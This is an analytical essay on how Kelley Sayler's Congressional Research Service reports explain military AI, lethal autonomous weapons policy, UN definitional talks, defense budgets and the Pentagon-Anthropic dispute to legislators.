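# How Kelley Sayler's Congressional Research Service reports frame military AI for legislators

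## Kelley Sayler, the Congressional Research Service and the reports on military AI

Kelley M. Sayler is a specialist in advanced technology and global security at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress. Since 2019, Sayler has written or updated CRS's main reports on military artificial intelligence and on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The US Department of Defense (DOD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, defines LAWS as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The reports explain DOD policy and foreign programs to legislators, set out disagreements among experts, and usually close with questions or options for Congress. CRS does not recommend which option to take, so any influence Sayler has on the debate comes from less visible choices,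 such as how to explain a term or which questions to include.

### A research staff that answers to Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress. It was founded in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service, and the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave it its present name and most of its duties. The act requires CRS to help committees, "without partisan bias," to appraise bills, estimate their probable results and weigh alternatives. CRS works for the members and committees of both chambers and their staff, so a Pentagon office or a newspaper cannot commission a report. CRS closes each publication, including *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), with a notice that it operates "solely at the behest of and under the direction of Congress."

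The 1970 law does not expressly forbid recommendations, and the duty to appraise bills could even be read as inviting recommendations. CRS reads its mandate more narrowly and makes no legislative or policy recommendations, though some of its analysts have contested how strict this rule is. The published reports follow the policy by wording options conditionally. In the paper on the AI company Anthropic, Sayler writes, "Should Congress decide that more oversight is needed," and then names steps that Congress may take. A CRS report of July 31, 2026 on Anthropic's disputes with the government takes the same approach. According to MeriTalk (2026), a trade outlet on government technology, it gives lawmakers the options of more oversight, new legislation or waiting for the courts, and endorses none of them.

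From the 1950s on, the yearly spending acts for the legislative branch barred CRS from using its funds to publish without a congressional committee's approval, and CRS regarded its reports as advice to its clients. Members of Congress could give copies to anyone they liked, so the reports reached the public unevenly. Lobbyists and subscribers to commercial services had them, while other citizens depended on advocacy groups that posted copies. In March 2018, Congress passed a provision in the Consolidated Appropriations Act (P.L. 115-141) that requires public posting of CRS's nonconfidential reports. The official website opened that September.

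The long report on military AI that Sayler later took over came out in between, on April 26, 2018. Five days later, Steven Aftergood (2018), who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, pointed the public to it. LegiStorm, a commercial database, still lists past revisions of Sayler's *Defense Primer* (2024) for sale at $24.95 each.

The 2018 law does not cover the confidential memoranda that CRS staff write for individual members, so outsiders cannot compare any that Sayler has written with her public reports.

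### Formats, versions and the yearly defense law

CRS product numbers begin with a prefix that shows the format. A Report (R) is a long study with footnotes and a table of contents; the November 2020 version of R45178, on AI and national security, is 39 pages long. An In Focus (IF) is a brief of two or three pages, and an Insight (IN) is a short note on a current event. CRS (2026) issued the first version of Sayler's Insight on Anthropic on March 13, two weeks after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

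A CRS report keeps the same number when its text is revised. The primer on US policy toward autonomous weapons, CRS's *Defense Primer* (2026), is numbered IF11150 and had reached version 15 by March 26, 2026, so a citation to "IF11150" without a date could refer to any of fifteen versions. The Anthropic Insight went through three versions in under six weeks, during which two federal courts ruled on the dispute.

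Part of this updating follows an annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA sets defense policy and authorizes spending by giving DOD permission to run programs and naming the sums that Congress may provide for them. Congress must provide the money itself through a separate appropriations act. The House and Senate armed services committees draft the NDAA, while the appropriations committees draft the spending bills. Congress can authorize a program and then fund it below the authorized level or not at all.

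Catherine Theohary and Sayler describe one such act in CRS's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Among other things, the act directs the secretary of defense to set up a team to assess AI models and bars DOD from using systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek unless the secretary grants a waiver. An NDAA can also withhold money. Section 1509 limits funds for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to connect the services' sensors and commanders, until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress.

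Replicator, a DOD program to field thousands of relatively cheap drones, shows the funding side more clearly. According to CRS's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), DOD asked to shift $300 million of fiscal 2023 funds into the program, secured $200 million in fiscal 2024 appropriations and requested another $500 million for fiscal 2025. CRS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a brief on AI and the size of the armed forces, also separates authorization from appropriations, treating the authorization of end strength (the maximum number of troops) as one tool of Congress and appropriations as another.

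The primers grow longer over time because each NDAA may add reporting requirements. The March 2026 text of IF11150 covers provisions from three successive acts. The FY2024 act requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, DOD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The FY2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of LAWS through 2029, and the FY2026 act adds a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

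### Sayler's career and the body of work

Before joining CRS, Sayler was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense policy think tank. CNAS's profile page, *Kelley Sayler*, places the fellowship in its Defense Strategies and Assessments Program and its Future of Warfare Initiative, and lists Sayler's articles on drones and unmanned bombers. Sayler's CRS byline was "Analyst in Advanced Technology and Global Security" as late as November 2024, but by January 2026 "Specialist" had replaced "Analyst."

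Sayler's work at CRS also covers military technologies other than AI. The reading list in CRS's *Defense Primer* (IF11105, November 2024 version) names Sayler as the author of a report on hypersonic weapons, which fly at least five times the speed of sound, and as the coordinator of another on directed-energy weapons such as lasers. IF11105 briefly covers six emerging technologies. Sayler's longer report, *Emerging Military Technologies* (2024), compares the United States with China and Russia on each of the same six.

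The table lists the eight products that matter most for military AI. States have held the international talks in the fifth row since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms control agreement. Deep fakes are realistic images, sound or video forged with AI.

| Number | Subject | First version | Latest known version | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R45178 | AI and national security | April 26, 2018 | November 10, 2020 | Daniel Hoadley and Nathan Lucas; later Sayler |
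| R46458 | Emerging military technologies | July 2020 | February 22, 2024 | Sayler |
| IF11105 | Emerging technologies, in brief | February 12, 2019 | January 6, 2026 | Sayler |
| IF11150 | US policy on LAWS | 2019 | March 26, 2026 | Sayler |
| IF11294 | International talks on LAWS | August 16, 2019 | February 25, 2025 | Zelin Liu and Michael Moodie; later Sayler |
| IF11333 | Deep fakes | October 2019 | April 2023 | Sayler and Laurie Harris |
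| IF12611 | Replicator drone program | March 12, 2024 | January 21, 2026 | Sayler |
| IN12669 | Pentagon-Anthropic dispute | March 13, 2026 | April 21, 2026 | Sayler |

One date in the table is inferred. Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026), a trade-press article, describes a CRS primer dated January 6, 2026. The article gives no report number, but the primer is almost certainly the next version of IF11105, because it covers the same six technologies and cites the same 2017 testimony by a senior general.

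Sayler has also written about military AI outside these eight, in the NDAA brief with Theohary and in an Insight, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Insight covers an August 2025 order that moved the Pentagon's AI office under its research and engineering chief. Sayler's latest known text on military AI is the April 21, 2026 version of the Anthropic Insight. Laurie Harris and Clare Y. Cho, not Sayler, wrote the July 2026 report on Anthropic, according to the website Legis1 (2026).

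### Inherited text

The names on R45178 changed between versions. The title page of the first, Hoadley and Lucas's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), lists Daniel S. Hoadley, a US Air Force fellow, and Nathan J. Lucas, a section research manager at CRS. By November 21, 2019, the title page listed only Sayler (2019). A footnote in the November 2020 version, CRS's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), credits Hoadley with originally writing the report and Sayler with updating it, but omits Lucas.

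Library catalogs and archives make it harder to tell who wrote what. Texas A&M University's library has a single record for all versions of R45178 and lists Hoadley and Lucas as its main authors. EveryCRSReport.com, a free archive, has removed authors' names from its copy of the 2018 text. Readers can easily cite Hoadley and Lucas for words that Sayler wrote in 2020, or Sayler for words that were already there in 2018.

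The brief on international talks has a similar history. CRS first issued it in August 2019 as Liu and Moodie's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) and has revised it five times since. A library record credits the April 2021 version to Sayler (2021) alone. Lucas had written about such weapons at length for CRS before Sayler did, and an older version of IF11150 refers readers to that separate report on LAWS, R44466.

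Treating a sentence that an updater left in a report as the updater's own judgment is risky, as two CRS statements about general AI show. The 2018 version of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (R45178), which Sayler inherited, states that experts generally expect "many decades" to pass before general AI, meaning systems with human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The sentence remained almost unchanged in November 2020. The 2024 version of R46458, a report Sayler did not inherit, states that general AI systems "do not yet—and may never—exist." The older sentence is about when experts expect general AI, while the newer one leaves open whether it will come at all. Because more than three years separate the two texts, the contrast cannot show that Sayler disagreed with the older sentence in 2020.

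Changes between versions are better evidence than text that was kept. In the January 30, 2019, revision of CRS's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the summary's description of AI changed from "unpredictable" to "may also be unpredictable." The same revision dropped a passage about a letter to the United Nations in which Elon Musk and 114 cosigners warned against autonomous weapons. But it is unclear whether Sayler, Hoadley or one of the managers who review CRS products before release decided on these edits, so the softer wording could reflect a reviewer's caution as easily as an author's conviction.

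The strongest evidence of Sayler's own framing is wording that recurs in products Sayler started and has maintained. IF11150 and the Anthropic Insight both explain that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of a weapon, only "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" someone uses it. Sayler used this explanation in a standing primer and again in a note on a live dispute, so it is fair to treat it as Sayler's settled way of explaining the policy to legislators. Sayler does not state in the reports whether the policy is a good one, because CRS does not allow recommendations.

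## How the reports define AI, autonomous weapons and human judgment

### Artificial intelligence without an official definition

The FY2019 NDAA required the secretary of defense to produce a definition of AI by August 13, 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) noted that December that the deadline had passed without one. In the November 2020 version of R45178, CRS's long report on military AI, Sayler wrote that there was still no official US government definition.

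Sayler instead gave the definition that Congress had written for one section of the same act. It has five parts, and a system needs to fit only one of them. The first covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that improve by learning from data. The other four cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, systems designed to think or act like a human, techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally. The parts overlap and together cover a great deal of ordinary software. In a footnote, Sayler referred readers to a critique by the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the secretary of defense and preferred a single definition based on processing information in pursuit of a goal.

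In June 2020, DOD's inspector general found that each military service defined AI differently, and that people within the same service sometimes did too. As a result, the services were inconsistent in which projects they reported to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that then coordinated DOD's AI work. For example, if the Army counted software that predicts engine failures as AI, but the Navy counted the same kind of software as routine maintenance, the center would oversee the Army's project and might never hear of the Navy's.

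Congress also has trouble tracking how much DOD spends on AI. Sayler put DOD's unclassified AI spending at $2.5 billion in fiscal 2021, up from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016, but the later figure includes autonomy. DOD's funding tables had no separate line for AI, and much of the money was included in larger programs. Sayler also gave the argument that adding a separate line could lead to "a false precision," because it is hard to say how much of a larger system's cost is AI.

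Four years later, the November 2024 version of the short primer IF11105 again reported that the government had no official definition of AI. Congress had put a general one into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, though agencies continued to use others. According to the primer, policymakers generally use "AI" to mean "a computer system capable of human-level cognition." That is much stricter than the five-part definition, and it fits awkwardly with the categories that follow. Narrow AI can perform only the specific task it was trained for. General AI could also perform tasks it was not specifically trained for, and artificial superintelligence could exceed human cognition across most tasks. The primer places all present systems in the narrow category, but by 2024 people were already using single language models to translate, program and summarize legal documents,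 often without separate training for each task, which makes those models hard to call narrow by the primer's own definition.

The 2020 text of R45178 is more dated. It describes every AI system of the time as narrow, and its forecast that general AI was many decades away cites only one source, an April 2020 guide that Greg Allen wrote for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Since then, developers have released general-purpose models that write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks as agents. People can still disagree about whether these models have "human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks," but "many decades" is no longer a fair summary of what experts expect. As of February 2026, CRS had not updated R45178, so the forecast is best read as a record of opinion in 2020.

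### Weapons classified by the operator's role

An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI. In R45178, Sayler notes that a robot may or may not run an AI algorithm, and that DOD classifies autonomous weapons by what they do without a person, regardless of their complexity. CRS explains in the March 2026 version of IF11150, its primer on US policy, that Directive 3000.09 uses the same basis for classification.

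The primer describes three categories of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon has a "human in the loop" because an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those. A human-supervised weapon has a "human on the loop" because an operator can monitor it and halt an attack. LAWS have a "human out of the loop" because they need no human intervention after activation.

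DOD defines human-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, although the primer contrasts them with LAWS. The definition, which Sayler quotes in R45178, begins "An autonomous weapon system." R45178 also treats "autonomous weapon system" and "lethal autonomous weapon system" as synonyms, though the definition does not require that the weapon kill anyone.

Suppose a naval officer picks out one enemy ship on a display and fires a missile that steers itself after launch and cannot be called back. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, of the type called "fire and forget," because a person chose the ship. Suppose instead that the officer launches a drone that circles over a stretch of coast for two hours, searches for air-defense radars and dives on the first one it finds. The officer chose the area and the kind of target, but the drone selected the particular radar, so DOD would class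 it as a LAWS. If an operator watches the drone and can stop the dive, it is a human-supervised weapon. These classifications would be the same even if the missile had far more advanced electronics than the drone.

In the February 2025 version of IF11294, the brief on international talks, Sayler reports that some analysts count Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air before it attacks, as a LAWS. Sayler also reports that the Harpy's manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous.

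The directive does not apply to some weapons, including unguided munitions, cyberspace capabilities and mines, even though a mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Sayler writes in the primer's second paragraph that, "contrary to a number of news reports," US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The Defense Department's directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to Sayler, this does not require manual control. For example, an officer who launches a drone against radars can exercise judgment by choosing the stretch of coast, a two-hour window and the type of target, and by determining that the attack will comply with the law of war, and nobody has to approve the drone's dive on a particular radar.

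To make an informed judgment, the officer has to know what the drone will do. The directive therefore requires training, doctrine and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It also requires tests in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and try to defeat the weapon. The drone would have to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it could not, it would have to break off or ask an operator for input. If machine learning later changed how the drone operates, DOD would have to test it again.

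Senior officials must also approve covered weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need."

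In September 2022, before DOD revised the directive, CRS wrote that the deputy secretary could waive the senior review but not the requirement for a legal review. Versions issued since the revision omit that exception. Other rules may still require legal reviews, so the omission does not show that DOD can now skip them, but a legislator who has only the current primer would not know to ask whether the waiver covers legal review.

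### Whether the United States has such weapons

The most telling changes in IF11150 concern a question of fact. The table gives the wording from five versions of the report, along with each version's question for Congress about the pace of US development.

| Version | Does the United States have LAWS? | Question about US development |
|---|---|---|
| CRS, September 12, 2022 | It "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory" | None |
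| CRS, May 15, 2023 | Same wording | Whether to "initiate or accelerate" it |
| CRS, February 1, 2024 | It "is not known to currently have LAWS in its inventory" | Same wording |
| CRS, January 2, 2025 | Same wording | Same wording |
| CRS, March 26, 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it is developing or has developed them | Whether to "slow or accelerate" it |

In 2022 and 2023, the sentence is an unqualified statement about the US arsenal. From February 2024 it covers what is publicly known, and in March 2026 it covers what senior officials have confirmed, so each version commits CRS to less than the one before. None of the later wordings implies that the United States has LAWS, and CRS gives no reason for the changes. The January 2023 revision of the directive cannot by itself explain the first change, because CRS's May 2023 version already describes the revised directive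 and keeps the old sentence.

An earlier revision removed a second assurance. The September 2022 version states that the United States was not developing LAWS and that, for this reason, no weapon had yet gone through the senior review. The May 2023 version contains neither statement, and the primer has not told legislators since then whether anyone has ever used the review process.

The change from "initiate" to "slow" also matters, because Congress can slow only a program that already exists. The 2026 question therefore makes most sense if some development is under way, but officials have not confirmed this, according to the same document.

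### DOD's definition beside the United Nations text

The most common definition of LAWS comes from the 2012 version of the directive, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article on the website of the US Air Force's Air University. States in the CCW talks have spent years trying to write their own definition.

A UN expert group provisionally agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in November 2024. It covered an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. In the February 2025 brief, Sayler quoted this text and called it similar to DOD's definition because both depend on the operator's role. Both do, but "and/or" made the UN text broader, since it also covered a weapon that identified and engaged a target without selecting it.

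By December 18, 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's evolving draft, had dropped "and/or" and required that a weapon be able to identify, select and engage a target. The group adopted its latest wording by consensus on September 4, 2026, and the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The text now describes weapons and components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without the system's human operator taking part.

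Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together." Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated," which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same. Sari doubts this because a sensor in a modern network may send data to one weapon today and another tomorrow, and under the new wording it might count as part of an autonomous weapon whenever it is capable of contributing. DOD's definition refers only to a "weapon system," so it doesn't specify how much of a network counts as part of the weapon either.

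The reference to loss of life is another difference from DOD's definition, though a smaller one than it appears. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair reads "capable of" as applying to this part of the sentence too. On that reading, the definition includes a weapon that could kill even when someone uses it only to destroy equipment.

The chair also recorded that a weapon can fall outside the text's description if it attacks a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members to attack, the description covers the weapon. So the drone searching for any radar on the coast is a LAWS under both definitions, while the missile fired at one chosen ship is not a LAWS under either.

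The DOD definition and the UN text could still classify a missile differently if it can search for its own target but DOD intends it only for targets a person has picked. DOD's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, as Sayler quotes it in R45178, covers a weapon "intended to only engage" such targets. The chair stated that the UN text depends only on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. Whether the UN text covers this missile would then depend on how states apply the exclusion for targets that people have chosen.

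Neither definition covers software that recommends targets to a person who then chooses. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes this point about the UN draft, citing the AI tools that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza as an example. DOD's wording also excludes such software, since a person still selects the target.

The March 2026 primer states that international forums have no agreed definition of LAWS. That statement now needs qualifying because the September text provides a working description, although it is non-binding and open to later change. In November the treaty's members agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

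### Human judgment and meaningful human control

Many critics of the US standard want a stricter one, "meaningful human control." Sayler uses that phrase in neither the March 2026 primer nor the February 2025 brief. The primer does contrast judgment with control, but as a correction to what is "often reported." A reader could therefore take the difference for only a reporting mistake and not learn that governments also disagree about it.

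At the expert group's meeting on August 31, 2026, Bangladesh's delegate argued that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to the specific targets against which someone may use force, according to the United Nations' (2026) automatic transcript. The delegate wanted the text to refer to "a group of specific targets," because "a specific group of targets" could let a weapon find individual targets within a broad category. DOD's phrase, "specific target groups," has the word order that Bangladesh objected to.

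Ireland also argued that the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. The officer who launched the drone may have known that the coast held only military radars at noon. By two o'clock, a civilian ship with a similar radar could have arrived, and the officer's judgment would not have taken it into account. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) addressed the same danger by stressing the draft's ban on using LAWS when people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law of war requires.

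In an August 2018 white paper that Sayler quotes in the primer, the US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. For example, a ship's defenses may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners may have days to choose a building to bomb. The government argued in a March 2018 white paper that automated selection and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. The US delegation has also argued that the existing law of war is sufficient to govern LAWS.

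This is a good answer to anyone who wants the same level of control over every weapon, but a weaker one to Bangladesh, which asked for a minimum. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment, and in practice DOD decides what is appropriate for its own weapons. However, Bangladesh's minimum is stricter than it may seem. LAWS by definition select their own targets, so requiring a person to determine each specific target would leave no lawful use for them. The choice between "judgment" and "control" is therefore largely about whether anyone may use such weapons.

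The December 2025 UN draft combines the two words, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." Its measures to secure this include limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. Several resemble the directive's requirement that weapons keep to the time and area a commander intends. Campaigners noticed that the draft's phrase leaves out "meaningful." The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a side event on September 1, 2026, whose title ends with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'." Three days later, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the references to judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

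## What the reports ask Congress to decide

Sayler usually closes a report on military AI with a section titled "Issues for Congress" or "Potential Questions for Congress." The discussion leading up to it follows a pattern in which "some analysts" or "proponents" hold one view, "others" or "critics" hold the opposite, and Congress "may consider" what to do. The footnotes identify these people, and sometimes there are fewer of them than the text suggests. In the 2020 version of R45178, Sayler writes that "some experts in the national security community" think DOD would waste taxpayers' money by repeating commercial AI research, but the footnote cites one person, the CIA's chief technology officer, speaking at a conference.

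### Three forecasts of AI in combat

R45178 ends with three forecasts of how much AI will change combat. People who expect a minimal impact argue that AI's safety problems may be impossible to solve, that current algorithms may reach their limits in about ten years, and that armed forces are slow to innovate in peacetime. Soldiers may also stop using a system if they find that it does less than its makers promised.

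Those who expect an evolutionary impact think AI will speed up existing weapons and staff work but will stay limited to narrow tasks under human oversight in the near future. They also expect any American advantage to shrink if China and Russia have comparable systems. Those who expect a revolution think AI could give one side much better information and faster decisions, and that eventually people could set the strategy while machines plan and carry out the fighting. Armed forces might then prefer large numbers of cheap systems to a few expensive ones.

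Sayler indicates the weight of each forecast with a rough count of the analysts who hold it. A "small number" expect a minimal impact, "most" expect at least an evolutionary one, and a "sizeable contingent" expect a revolution. No survey supports these proportions. Sayler then suggests that Congress "may consider these future scenarios" in its oversight but does not connect any of them to a particular vote, though they imply different priorities. Congress risks spending too much on AI if it changes little, and spending too little or setting limits too late if it transforms combat.

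Part of the evolutionary forecast is already out of date. By 2026, DOD and other agencies were using the general-purpose model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Anthropic statements that CRS quotes.

### Money, purchasing and staff

In 2020, Congress faced the question of whether DOD's unclassified AI budget was large enough. The budget had roughly quadrupled in five years to $2.5 billion for fiscal 2021. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, a former director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had called funding a barrier to progress, and some experts warned of an "innovation deficit." Critics of larger budgets said companies were already doing the research and taking products 90 percent of the way to military use. Others said DOD had trouble adopting commercial products, so Congress might need to reform the purchasing rules.

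In the 2024 version of R46458, Sayler reports that DOD's unclassified request for AI in fiscal 2024 was about $1.8 billion. That is more than a quarter below the figure for 2021, but the 2021 figure includes autonomy, so the two may not be comparable. Without a separate budget line for AI, a legislator cannot easily check. More recent budget documents have the same problem. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators recommend about $1.07 trillion for defense. They put nearly $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request into a group of priorities that includes drones, munitions and shipbuilding, with no total for AI.

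The best-known figure on purchasing should also be read with care. Sayler reported in 2020 that DOD took an average of 91 months to get from comparing possible systems to having a first version ready for use, while commercial companies delivered software in six to nine months. But the DOD figure includes time before anyone has settled what the system must do, while the commercial figure covers the first round of development. In 2024 Sayler cited the same page of the same study for a different average, 81 months, and applied it only to information technology programs. Even 81 months is nine times the longest commercial figure, so the argument that DOD buys software slowly probably still holds.

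Project Maven, which uses AI to search drone footage, is the main counterexample. DOD set it up in April 2017 and was using a commercial prototype in combat by December. Critics respond that DOD would have to repeat this across the department. Sayler also cites a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The 12 companies in the study that had chosen not to work with DOD all gave the complexity of its purchasing process as a reason. Because these companies had already stayed away, the study cannot show how many others the process deters. Companies also worry about losing control of their intellectual property, since DOD has pressed some of them for unlimited rights to data and software.

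Sayler gives two reasons why DOD struggles to hire AI specialists: its pay and research funding lag well behind those of private companies, and many technologists believe they can change more, and faster, outside government. Higher pay would help with the first problem, and short assignments might help with the second. The Defense Digital Service has already brought in private-sector workers for one or two years. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, proposed that DOD pay for people's advanced technical education in return for two days of training a month and two weeks of exercises a year.

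The personnel sections of R45178 and R46458 do not give the number of AI specialists DOD employs or needs, so legislators cannot judge the size of the shortage from them. The 2020 account of reluctant companies is also out of date. It describes how Google's employees pushed the company to leave Project Maven in 2018, and it cites a survey in which nearly 80 percent of leaders at several top Silicon Valley companies rated the technology community's relationship with DOD as poor or very poor. But in July 2025, Google was one of four AI developers to receive DOD contracts worth up to $200 million each.

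### Competition and the risks of speed

Sayler wrote in 2020 that China planned to build an AI industry worth about $21.7 billion by 2020 and to lead the world by 2030. Most analysts saw an advantage in the close ties between its companies, universities, armed forces and government. Others pointed to wasteful funding and a shortage of experienced engineers. China's lack of recent combat experience might be a weakness, or it might leave Chinese officers freer to develop new ideas.

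Russia lagged well behind but aimed to robotize 30 percent of its military equipment by 2025. Sayler noted in 2024 that Russia ranked 22nd in the world in AI publications. Some analysts thought such rankings might not matter, because Russia had become a disruptive force in cyberspace without ever leading in internet technology.

These comparisons favor moving faster, but the same report describes the dangers of speed. Suppose ships from two rival navies patrol close together with automated defenses that react within seconds. Whichever side fires first gains an advantage, so each has a reason to fire first. If one system misreads a maneuver and fires, the other may respond before an officer on either ship can intervene. Sayler presents the incentive to strike first, accidental escalation and the loss of human control as possible results of a revolution in combat. Some experts also thought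 China's hurry might make its systems less safe, and that a more cautious United States might end up with more capable ones.

Sayler asks, "What measures can Congress take to help manage the AI competition globally?" "Manage" could mean staying ahead or avoiding an unintended war. The measures Sayler then discusses mostly concern Chinese investment in American technology, including a 2018 law that expanded the government's power to review foreign deals.

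### Replicator as a test of oversight

The Replicator drone program raises several of these issues. DOD unveiled it in August 2023 and promised thousands of drones within two years, partly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By the summer of 2025, DOD had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defense official whom CRS cites in the January 2026 version of IF12611.

Sayler's main question is whether Congress knows enough to judge the program. DOD released few details about the systems it had chosen, citing security, and some members said they had trouble getting information. Congress therefore had to consider DOD's funding requests with little public information about what the program might cost in total. It could approve, reject or change the requests, require reports, or direct GAO to review the program.

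CRS also lists doubts about the drones. They may lack the range or weather resistance for a war in the Pacific, and DOD's inspector general began examining these issues in July 2024. Paying for the drones could take money from munitions and anti-ship missiles, and operating thousands of them might require many people whom DOD also needs elsewhere.

Sayler goes to great lengths to give every issue two sides, as a passage on Replicator shows. Some observers told Congress that the program needed money not tied to a single fiscal year. Sayler writes that "others might argue" that such funding would weaken Congress's control over spending. The objection is serious, but Sayler does not attribute it to anyone who has made it.

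The brief is dated January 2026, but its latest funding figure is the fiscal 2025 request. It does record that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth moved the second part of Replicator, which covers defenses against small drones, to a new task force in August 2025, and that DOD announced the first purchase for it on January 11, 2026.

### Whether to ban or restrict autonomous weapons

The central dispute in IF11294, the brief on international talks that Sayler now maintains, is over a preemptive ban on LAWS. The ban would be preemptive because the UN talks exclude existing weapons. The February 2025 version lists 29 states and about 165 nongovernmental organizations in favor. Supporters argue that nobody may be accountable when such a weapon kills the wrong people. They also doubt that it can distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military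 gain, as the law of war requires.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, also cites the operational risks of hacking, software errors and unexpected interactions with the environment. Some supporters also appeal to the Martens Clause, a passage in an 1899 treaty about "the dictates of the public conscience." Critics reply that nobody has ever used the clause to ban a weapon.

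Eleven states, including the United States and Russia, are listed as opponents of a ban on LAWS. They argue that LAWS could strike more accurately than other weapons and that human operators would remain accountable for deploying them. Some fear that a ban would hold back civilian research, such as work on robots that care for the elderly. Russia adds that there is no proper legal precedent for banning an entire class of weapons in advance.

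The two sides disagree most directly about the communications link between weapon and operator. Opponents of a ban value LAWS because they could keep working where an enemy jams communications. Supporters worry that without a link, nobody could call off an attack that goes wrong. The two sides also disagree about swarms. Opponents argue that large groups of drones could overwhelm an enemy's defenses, while supporters warn that they could give terrorists a fairly cheap weapon of mass destruction.

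China is in neither group. It supports a ban only on "unacceptable" LAWS, which it defines as lethal, autonomous, impossible to stop, capable of killing indiscriminately and able to learn on their own. Analysts whom Sayler cites say such weapons could not comply with the law of war anyway, so China would give up little by banning them.

The March 2026 version of IF11150 raises questions for Congress about competitors' progress and US defenses against autonomous systems, whether to slow or accelerate US development, how to balance research with ethics, what restrictions to place on DOD, and whether current reviews and legal standards are sufficient. It gives as an example of a restriction a limit on using LAWS "without human involvement." This makes sense only if "involvement" means the decision to deploy the weapon, since LAWS by definition select their own targets. DOD's directive already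 requires human judgment in that decision, so the restriction would mainly turn DOD's policy into law.

So far Congress has mostly asked for information about LAWS. The provisions in the last three NDAAs (section 251 for FY2024, section 1066 for FY2025 and section 1061 for FY2026) require notices and reports, and none prohibits a weapon.

### The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute

IN12669 covers a dispute between DOD and Anthropic that was still developing when Sayler wrote about it. Anthropic was one of the four companies with DOD contracts from July 2025. News reports linked its model, Claude, to the January 2026 operation in which the United States captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. After Anthropic reportedly asked how DOD had used the model, officials worried that the company might try to limit other military uses, and DOD asked AI companies to permit the use of their models for "all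 lawful purposes."

Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept DOD's terms, and the company refused on February 26, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed DOD to designate the company a supply-chain risk, barred defense contractors from working with it and allowed up to six months for the transition. Anthropic challenged these orders on March 9 in a federal district court in California and in the D.C. Circuit,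 a federal appeals court in Washington.

CRS notes that DOD is not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, within an autonomous weapon. As far as the public record shows, the weapons part of the dispute was about permission for future use.

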